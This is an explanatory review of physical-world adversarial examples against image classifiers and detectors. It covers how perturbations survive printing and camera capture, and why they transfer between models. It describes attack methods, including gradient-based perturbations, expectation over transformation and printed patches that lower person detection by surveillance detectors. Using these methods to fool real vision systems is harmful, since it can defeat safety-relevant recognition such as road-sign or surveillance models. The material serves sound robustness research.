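# Physical-world adversarial examples that transfer across models and cameras: the role of robust features

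## Adversarial examples and the path from image file to camera

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would still judge the input correctly. Most of the research concerns images. For example, an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, may correctly label a photograph of a washing machine. The label then changes when someone shifts the pixel values by amounts that look like faint noise at most. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, credit the groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio with discovering how to find such changes systematically, at about the same time.

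A physical-world adversarial example is a print or an object that reaches the model through a camera. Patterns that work well as image files often fail when printed or made into objects, and they often fail on models other than the one used to compute them. One proposed explanation is that such patterns exploit non-robust features, regularities that help a model predict but that a small disturbance can reverse, and that patterns built from robust features would work better. Judging this explanation requires knowing what an attacker computes and what happens to the result on its way to the model.

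### What the attacker computes

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the standard problem like this:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The original image $x$ is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ is the altered image. $P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y_t$, the wrong class the attacker wants. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps its size, $\|x' - x\|_p$. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets each value change by at most 8. To solve the problem, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each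 pixel value to raise the probability of $y_t$, and changes the image in that direction in one or more steps.

A targeted adversarial example must produce one chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, as an untargeted example may. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a sticker on a coffee mug and aimed for the label "cash machine". The targeted success rate was 71.4%, while the untargeted rate for the same mug was 100%. A patch drops the limit on the size of the change and confines it to one region, where the pixels may take nearly any value, so it is plainly visible.

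Computing a gradient requires access to a model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it except, perhaps, its responses to queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to a system can still compute a pattern on another model and hope that it also works on that system. The source model (called a "surrogate" in many papers) is the one used to compute the gradient, and the target model is the one the attacker tests the pattern on without having known its internals. Model transfer is the pattern's success on a model other than its source model. Camera transfer is its success when the picture comes from a camera that nobody considered when making the pattern.

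### From file to model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe the route of a physical pattern as "virtual-real-virtual" and put it into one expression. The model receives

$$x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for manufacturing the pattern, $\mathcal{R}$ for capturing it again with a camera, and $c$ for the conditions at that moment. The expression is compact, and it hides a lot of machinery.

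Manufacturing usually means printing. A printer can produce only some of the colours that a file can hold, and it reproduces those with some error. In colour 3D printing, Athalye and colleagues found that the error also varied from print to print. Wang and colleagues expect a low-resolution printer or a rough paper surface to lose detail that the pattern needs.

The scene then changes how the pattern appears to the camera. Lighting alters its brightness and colour, distance determines how many pixels it fills, and an oblique view foreshortens it. Eykholt and colleagues add that a digital perturbation can cover the whole image, including the background, whereas someone who alters a real object cannot control the background, which changes as the camera moves.

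The lens blurs whatever is out of focus and can bend shapes near the edge of the frame. The sensor then turns the light into a finite grid of numbers and adds noise. Each cell of the grid averages all the light that falls on it, so detail finer than the grid disappears. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) calculate this loss for a decal two metres wide and 256 dots across, seen from a height at which one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. About seven dots fall within the width of each pixel, so the whole decal is some 36 pixels wide. Changes in contrast too faint for the sensor to detect are also lost.

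Most camera sensors record only red, green or blue at each point. The image signal processor (ISP), the part of the camera that turns these raw readings into a colour image, estimates the two missing values. It also corrects the colour balance, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. Manufacturers tune these steps differently, so two phones can produce different pixel values from the same light. A filter that removes faint pixel-level noise can also remove a faint pixel-level perturbation.

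Next, JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and small perturbations often consist of such detail. Finally, software crops the picture and rescales it to the size the model accepts, which blends neighbouring pixels again. Cropping also affects how often an attack succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues at first cropped every photograph of their altered stop sign by hand, and one sticker design reached targeted success rates of 100% and 80% on two road-sign classifiers. With partly random crops, the rates averaged 70% and 60%.

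### The first test with printed images

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) first tested whether small perturbations survive the path from image file to camera, by printing adversarial images and photographing them. The paper compared three ways of computing a perturbation, using Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, both to compute the perturbations and to classify the photographs.

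The "fast" method takes a single step, $x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true}))$. It moves each pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient of the model's loss $J$, which rises as the probability of the true class falls. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of size 1 and trims the result back to the budget after each. The "least-likely class" method takes the same small steps towards whichever class has the lowest probability for that image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

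Kurakin and colleagues deliberately kept the procedure ordinary. They printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop the images and warp them back into squares. They tested 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack method and perturbation budget. They did not adapt the perturbations for the camera, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what a more specialized attack could do.

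They also introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of altered images that the model labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. It counts only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. The table gives their results for two budgets. The middle columns show the share of images that the model labelled correctly, so a low number means a strong attack.

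| Method and budget (of 255) | Clean photos | Adversarial files | Adversarial photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Fast, 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

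The least-likely-class method at budget 16 was much more effective than the fast method on the original image files, but less effective once the images were printed and photographed with a phone. The fast method lost almost none of its effect overall, while the least-likely-class method lost most of its effect. Some of the remaining errors are not due to the perturbation, because the model also mislabels many unaltered images after they are printed and photographed. With the least-likely-class method at budget 16, accuracy on adversarial photos was only 11 points below accuracy on clean ones. At budget 4, the gap was one point, or about one image.

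Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the iterative methods' many small steps, which produce finer perturbations that are more easily destroyed when the image is captured by a camera. A second experiment supports this explanation. They selected images on which the attack had already succeeded as a file, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. With the fast method, these images survived capture better than randomly chosen ones, with a destruction rate of 5.1% at budget 16. With the iterative methods they survived worse (60.0% destroyed for basic iterative, 87.5% for least-likely class), so high confidence on the source file did not indicate a durable perturbation for those methods.

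They then applied simple digital changes one at a time to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80 or 90% for the iterative methods. So, at least for small perturbations, a camera seems much more likely to undo an adversarial example by losing fine detail than by changing the overall tone.

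The experiment used only one printer, one phone and one classifier. Any loss of the true label counted as a success, even for the method that aims at a particular class, so there is no targeted success rate. The evidence on other models is a demonstration in which several printed images fooled a phone app, with no success rate reported.

### How to count a success

As the column for clean photos suggests, a model may mislabel a photograph for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues therefore photograph the object twice from each position, with and without the pattern, and keep only the positions from which the model labels the clean object correctly. Their attack success rate is the share of those positions from which the model gives the altered object the target label. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which used printed traffic signs, also confirmed first that all four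 of its classifiers labelled every clean photograph correctly.

Athalye and colleagues use a different measure, "adversariality", which is the share of all sampled views that get the target label, whether or not the model recognizes the clean object from the same view. In their simulated tests on flat images, random rotation, rescaling and noise alone reduced accuracy on clean images to 70.0%. Percentages from the two measures are not directly comparable.

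Patch experiments need a further control, because anything stuck onto an object hides part of it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tested patches digitally against a detector, a model that locates and names objects in an image. A patch of random noise lowered the share of people the detector found from 100% to 87%, and their best optimized patch lowered it to 26%. Only the difference between these two results is evidence of the optimized pattern's effect. Shrestha and colleagues compare every rate with a control of the same size and attribute much of the raw success against detectors to the mere presence of an applied object.

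### Planning for the camera

Later work accounted for the path from image file to camera during optimization, rather than leaving the pattern's survival to chance. An early example is *Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. Two terms it minimized became standard. The non-printability score adds up, over the pixels of a pattern, how far each colour is from the colours a printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers usually use a generic palette instead of measuring their own printer. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimizing it favours smooth patches of colour over pixel-level noise.

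Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with the scene and the camera. It replaces the probability for one fixed image with an average over randomly sampled changes $t$, such as rotations, scales, lighting and noise:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right]$$

with a penalty for visible difference from the original. Their best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that the source model labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The method offers no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution $T$, and a camera that processes images in some way $T$ does not cover is exactly such a condition.

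Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to the surroundings by optimizing one patch for its expected success over many background images, positions and transformations, so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed. When they printed the patch and tried it on a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suspected that printing had weakened it, since they had not optimized for printable colours. The cause could equally have been the app's model, which they had not used to make the patch, or the phone's camera. The test changed all three at once, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

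The term "transferability" is ambiguous in this field. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it both for success on unseen detectors and for survival through printing and imaging, but one can weaken without the other. In *The Outline of Deception*, success rates fell once the signs were printed on paper, while the pattern's effect stayed consistent across the four classifiers. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a new camera changes $\mathcal{R}$ but not the model, while a new model leaves $\mathcal{R}$ unchanged. Whether a physical pattern survives capture and whether it affects another model are therefore separate questions.

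## What makes a feature robust

On the robust-feature account, a pattern made from robust features should both survive capture by a camera and work on models its maker never saw. Whether this is plausible depends on what "robust" means, which is narrower here than in everyday use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out the definitions now in common use. They attributed both adversarial examples and their transfer between models to non-robust features.

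### The definitions

To keep the formulas simple, Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance one that measures how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale it so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho$ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

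In other words, the feature's value times the correct label, averaged over images drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, is at least $\rho$. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label.

A useful feature is robust (in full, "robustly useful") if, for some $\gamma$ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

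For each image, an attacker first picks the change $\delta$, from a stated set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, that makes the product as low as possible. The feature is robust if the average of these products is still at least $\gamma$.

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test with a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can therefore push the average below zero, which makes the feature point to the wrong class.

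Robustness is defined relative to the set $\Delta$, so it makes little sense to call a feature robust without saying which perturbations it is robust against. The definition does not involve people. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) later gave a slightly stricter version, in which a robust feature must predict the label and also change very little under small perturbations.

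In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and uses the sign of the total as its answer. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves its predictions, robust or not. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss that any perturbation in the set $\Delta$ can cause, which discourages the model from relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

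### A worked example

Suppose pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and every image in one class contains a faint checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, which brightens the light squares by 0.05 and darkens the dark squares by 0.05. In the other class, the light and dark squares are swapped. An image's score is 20 times the average of its pixel values, with the sign flipped for pixels that are dark squares in the first class. If the rest of the picture averages out, the score is 20 × 0.05 = 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so the usefulness is 1, the highest possible value.

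Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 (about 13 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255). Darkening the light squares and brightening the dark ones by that amount changes the checkerboard's amplitude from 0.05 to −0.05 and the score from 1 to −1. The image now contains the other class's checkerboard at its normal strength.

A bold feature, by contrast, could be a left half that is white and a right half that is black in one class, and the reverse in the other. The score is the average pixel value with the right half counted negatively, so the feature's strength is again 1. The same attacker can only reduce it to 0.9. A classifier that gives the checkerboard somewhat more weight than the bold feature will change its answer, although the bold feature has hardly changed.

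Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that covers both cases. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $a$ and an attack budget $\epsilon$,

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator measures how much the weighted sum varies over the data, and it is 1 in both examples. When the budget limits each pixel separately, the numerator is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 20 for the checkerboard and 1 for the bold feature. This gives 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 for the checkerboard and 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 for the bold feature. The factor of 20 makes the faint checkerboard useful by amplifying its signal, but it also makes it fragile because it amplifies the attacker's change by the same amount.

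Ilyas and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple case in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss an attacker can cause is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Directions in which the data hardly vary are dangerous because a step that is small in pixel values is large compared with the differences between real images along them.

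### The same features in front of a camera

A mild blur, which replaces every pixel in a two-by-two block with the block's average, erases the checkerboard. Each block holds two light and two dark squares, so the score drops to 0. The blur also erases the attacker's reversed checkerboard, so the perturbation stops working, much as Kurakin and colleagues' finest perturbations did after being printed and photographed with a phone. The bold feature remains almost intact. If all features were like these two, those that resist small pixel changes would also survive cameras, and those that don't would not, so the robust-feature account would be nearly true by definition.

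Two other features show that resistance to an attacker and resistance to camera effects don't always go together. In the first, images of one class are strongly orange all over and those of the other are strongly blue, and the score is half the difference between average red and average blue. Changing each value by 0.1 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.9, but white balance, the camera's correction for coloured light, can remove the feature completely if it shifts the colour channels until their averages match. The second feature is a faint, broad shading that makes the left half of the picture 0.05 brighter and the right half 0.05 darker, with the score again multiplied by 20. The attacker can reverse it as easily as the checkerboard, but blur changes it only in a thin strip down the middle.

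| Feature | Clean score | Worst change of 0.1 per pixel | Blur | White balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint checkerboard | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bold light and dark halves | 1 | 0.9 | about 1 | 1 |
| Strong uniform colour | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint broad shading | 1 | −1 | about 1 | 1 |

A feature can be robust to small pixel changes without being robust to a camera, and vice versa. The shading matters most for physical attacks because it is a non-robust feature that an attacker can reverse with a small change, and that change survives the camera's blur.

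The definition also takes the worst change in the set, whereas the changes a camera makes come from its optics and software and aren't chosen to fool the model. Random sensor noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel would shift the checkerboard's score by only about 0.02 on an image of 100 by 100 pixels, because the errors mostly cancel. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.1 shifts it by 2. A definition of robustness to a camera would put the camera's own changes into $\Delta$ and probably replace the worst case with an average.

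Experiments with trained models support the same conclusion, though less clearly than the toy example. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting the test images in 15 ways. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.1% under Gaussian blur, from 67.7% to 82.8% under one kind of noise, and from 80.1% to 85.4% under JPEG compression. It lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 72.6% under fog and from 82.3% to 77.0% under contrast changes.

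Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to frequency. Blur and noise mostly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast affect broad variations in brightness, which the adversarially trained model relies on more. The fog result is convincing. The contrast result is weaker than it looks because adversarial training lowered accuracy more on clean images, from 96.3% to 87.3%, than on images with altered contrast.

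Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found larger benefits from adversarial training. They trained classifiers on five sets of small medical images and averaged their accuracy over corruptions that included blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. Adversarial training improved the average on four of the five sets, for example from 27.7% to 60.9% on one and from 24.9% to 45.8% on another. But an average can hide a loss on a particular corruption. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the average also rose, from 77.3% to 81.0%, even though accuracy on fog fell. Both teams applied the corruptions in software and did not test with a camera.

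### Low-frequency, visible, semantic and durable patterns

Low-frequency features, which vary slowly across an image, are not always robust, though people often describe robust features this way. The faint shading is as low-frequency as a pattern can be without being uniform, yet a small change reverses it. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed against an ordinary model contain more fine detail than natural images, while those computed against an adversarially trained model are concentrated in lower frequencies. They also found that the ordinary model is sensitive to added noise at all but the very lowest frequencies. They therefore expect an attacker who searches only among low-frequency changes to find errors easily, and they do not expect a filter that removes fine detail to stop such an attacker.

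The effect of fine detail on a classifier can depend on how it lines up with the rest of the picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,140 unaltered ImageNet photographs (4.3% of the 50,000 they tested) that an ordinary classifier mislabels and an adversarially trained one gets right. Filtering out the fine detail restored the correct label for 31.8% of them. Some of this recovery is probably a selection effect, because the ordinary model was wrong on every image in the group to begin with, so no alteration could lower its accuracy. When they transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, the wrong label came with it in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail was rarely enough by itself to cause the error. Trimming 2% at the edges took about a third of the images out of the group, but others replaced them and the group's size barely changed.

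Whether people can see a feature is also a poor guide to whether it is robust. The faint shading would show as a soft edge down the middle of a plain picture, but it is still non-robust. Conversely, Yin and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the finest detail, and it reached about 50% accuracy on images that look almost blank to a person.

A semantic feature responds to what a picture means, such as the presence of a dog. Robust features are often semantic, but the definition doesn't require it. If most photographs of cows show green fields, a large area of green is a robust feature for "cow", even though it has nothing to do with the animal. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that non-robust features can also be semantic. They think many of them respond to small pieces of meaningful things, such as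 a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and look meaningless only in isolation.

Expectation over transformation can make a perturbation durable, meaning that its effect on the source model survives the sampled rotations, blurs and lighting changes. Robustness is a property of features, and it also requires that the feature predict labels on natural images. If an attacker with a small budget optimized over random blurs against a classifier that uses all four features in the table, the optimization would leave the checkerboard alone and reverse the shading. The resulting perturbation would be durable but would work almost entirely through a non-robust feature. A printed pattern that keeps fooling its source model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that robust features are responsible.

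### Training on robust or non-robust features alone

Real images do not come with a list of features, so Ilyas and colleagues separated robust from non-robust features indirectly. They adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and treated the activations in its last layer before the output as the features it used. For each training image, they picked another at random and altered it step by step until it produced nearly the same activations as the first. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The random starting image has no systematic connection with that label, so whatever predicts the label in the altered image should be a feature that the robust model uses. They called the result a robust dataset, and built a non-robust dataset the same way using an ordinary model.

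They then trained new classifiers on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The last two columns of the table show accuracy under attack. The attack budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Clean images | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
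| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which supports the claim that the vulnerability lies partly in the data. But this resistance is much weaker than that from adversarial training, especially at the larger budget. At budget 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell from 77% on the images the model had learned from to 62% on unseen images rebuilt in the same way, and to 48% on ordinary test images.

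In their second experiment, they added a small perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary model assigned it to a wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet a new classifier trained only on this dataset was right on 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they relabelled every class as the next one, so the robust features always indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, the two accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

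A check with perturbations from an adversarially trained model gave the opposite result. In the harder version, the new classifier was right on only 5.8% of the test images but matched the shifted labels on 65.5%, because it had learned what the images visibly show and associated it with the wrong labels.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on their medical images. Classifiers trained only on non-robust features beat chance on all five sets. Accuracy was 59.2% on one set where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on another where guessing gives 50%.

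Several researchers questioned the interpretation of the second experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the perturbations also carry faint robust cues, which explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The harder version reasonably answers this objection, since robust cues from the original image can only lower accuracy there. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and showed that a classifier trained on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels can still do well on the true labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that use no features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of the vulnerability.

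Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree but reply that their harder experiment rules out this explanation, because a classifier that learned such a mixture would have associated the robust part with the wrong label.

Springer and colleagues combined the two methods to test whether robust and non-robust features overlap. They trained a classifier on shifted labels, as in the harder version, and tested it on images rebuilt with an adversarially trained model. Its accuracy was 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes, about twice chance, and 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance. These results are fair evidence of some overlap, but they do not show that most non-robust features are pieces of meaningful patterns.

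### Are non-robust features real?

The models in all these experiments learned from labelled images, which is called supervised training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature that helps under only one training method is more like a shortcut than a real property of the images. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained models on them in four ways: supervised training; contrastive learning, which teaches a model to recognize two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each model.

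Relative usefulness is the accuracy reached with the altered data divided by the accuracy reached with the original images. The score is the lowest of the four results. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Using the minimum is strict, since one unsuitable method decides the score, but the gap is also wide for contrastive learning alone (0.791 against 0.433 on CIFAR-10).

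The non-robust data came from attacking a supervised model, which could give supervised training an advantage. Li and colleagues tested this by attacking a contrastive model instead. Contrastive training on the resulting data reached 60.0% accuracy, while supervised training reached only 18.7%. Non-robust features thus seem to be specific to the way a model learns.

This result is compatible with the original definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. Ilyas and colleagues had already said in their *Discussion and Author Responses* that the data may contain useful non-robust features that not every model learns. But the result weakens the idea that non-robust features are as much a part of the images as robust ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also describes the result as a difficulty for the theory when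 it is extended beyond supervised models.

Li and colleagues also object that models trained on the robust data show little robustness to AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. For supervised training at the original budget of 0.5, though, they measured 18.9% accuracy under attack, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Accuracy fell to 12.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 4 levels out of 255, which permits a larger total change. Accuracy at the original budget also ranged from 8.2% to 20.8% depending on the random flips, crops and colour changes used during training. The objection holds fully for the other training methods. Under attack, models trained on the robust data had 0.2% accuracy with contrastive learning and 2.7% with masked image modelling.

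Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reply to this second objection in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They confirmed the gap on CIFAR-10, where, with changes of up to 8 levels, an adversarially trained model kept 61.6% accuracy and a model trained normally on robust data kept 2.0%. They then asked whether the successful attacks on the second model exploited features of the data or "bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. They trained four more copies of the model from different random starting points. They counted an adversarial example as using features if it also changed the copies' answers, and as a bug if it hardly affected them. At 8 levels, fewer than one in ten of the successful attacks counted as bugs.

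Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had reappeared. An ordinary model trained on pictures rebuilt to contain robust features can still learn fragile ways of reading those pictures, because a feature depends on both the image and how the model processes it. On this view, the failure of the robust dataset shows only that changing the training pictures cannot force a model to use robust features, not that those features are too weak to make a model robust. The argument does not affect Li and colleagues' result on usefulness. The test for bugs also assumes that what similar models share is features of the data, so it is not independent evidence that shared features cause transfer.

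In one check on that assumption, they computed ordinary adversarial examples with a budget of 16 levels and a second set designed not to affect the copies, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both. The ordinary examples still received the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the second set, 85.7% of which reverted to the correct label. The model had seen the same kinds of alteration in training, and the test did not include printed images. Even so, perturbations that by this account work through non-robust features withstood changes like those introduced by a camera's position and colour processing.

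## Why perturbations transfer between models, or fail to

Two explanations of transfer between models seem to contradict each other. Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because different models learn the same non-robust features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argue that targeted perturbations usually fail to transfer because ordinary models share few features. Both groups use the same definition of a feature and have experiments to support their explanations.

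### The case for shared non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as part of the data. On this view, two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of photograph tend to learn the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature for one classifier will reverse it for the other. In the toy example with the faint checkerboard, the attack works whichever model the attacker used to find the checkerboard, as long as the target model also relies on it.

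They tested this with the images they had perturbed and relabelled so that every class became the next one. The perturbations came from a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that scans an image with small learned filters). They trained five architectures on the relabelled images. An architecture that then does well on ordinary test images has probably learned the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, because the robust features would lead it to the wrong class. Next, they measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained model of each architecture. The better an architecture had learned from the relabelled images, the more often the adversarial examples fooled it. They found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks at Nakkiran's suggestion.

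Five points are weak evidence for a correlation, and an architecture might do better on both measures because it resembles ResNet-50 in some other way. The result also shows only which architectures have more in common with ResNet-50, not that any of them shares most of its features.

As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, Nakkiran (2019) offered a counterexample to the feature account by designing perturbations that fool their source model but do not transfer, and found that a classifier could not learn to recognize ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their account, since the perturbations that failed to transfer also contained nothing useful to learn. But the result supports only half of their claim, that perturbations containing real features will transfer. It leaves open whether something else can also make a perturbation transfer.

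### The case against much overlap

Springer and colleagues use targeted transfer as a test of shared features. If a perturbation computed to make one model label an image "teapot" has the same effect on a second model, the two models are probably using similar information in a similar way. By this test, ordinary models share little. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and the usual training loss, seven of eight other convolutional networks gave the target label for only 5% to 13% of the altered images. The rate was 0.8% on ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. It was 0.1% on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with short texts instead of class labels. Random guessing among a thousand classes would give the same 0.1%.

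They conclude that ordinary networks overlap only slightly, or only in a few very vulnerable features. On this view, transfer between ordinary networks is somewhat accidental, whereas Ilyas and colleagues would expect it.

### The attack's goal, the architecture and the training method

The two groups may disagree because they have different attacks in mind. An untargeted attack can succeed with a small overlap between models, since it only has to weaken the evidence for the right class until another class scores higher. A targeted attack has to build up evidence for one particular class, and the target model has to respond to that evidence.

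In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that untargeted attacks transferred more often than targeted ones. They counted an untargeted transfer as successful if both models labeled the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly, and defined targeted success similarly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used an ordinary ResNet-50 to create perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. These fooled MobileNet v2 in 49.3% of untargeted attacks and 19.5% of targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-18 as the source and VGG16 as the target, the rates were 90.6% and 53.5%.

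Whether an attack is targeted matters, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A targeted transfer rate of 53.5% among ten classes is far too high for two models with almost nothing in common, and Ilyas and colleagues found their pattern for targeted attacks too. The number of classes probably explains much of the disagreement, since Ilyas and colleagues used ten classes or nine broad ones, while Springer and colleagues used all thousand ImageNet classes, many of which differ only in detail.

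Architectural similarity predicts transfer less well than one might expect. Using a loss that works better for targeted attacks, Springer and colleagues achieved a 77.9% success rate from an ordinary ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but only 15.3% to ResNet-50 v2, a revised version of the source model's design. This shows that a similar architecture doesn't guarantee high transfer, but it isn't a clean test of architecture, because they used ready-made models that may also differ in training and image preparation.

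The training method seems to matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues attacked models trained in the four ways described earlier, always through the classification loss. Adversarial examples transferred well among three architectures trained with labels (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3), but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Any wrong class counted as a success, so the difficulty of targeted attacks cannot explain the poor transfer.

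A second experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with labels and one by contrastive learning, and perturbed images by up to 4 levels to raise either the classification loss or the contrastive loss. In both networks, raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. What an attacker damages therefore depends on both the network and the task the loss describes.

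Given these results, the two explanations are mostly compatible. Classifiers that learn a few classes from labels share enough non-robust features for many perturbations to transfer. This overlap shrinks as the number of classes grows and training methods diverge, and targeted attacks are the first to transfer less often.

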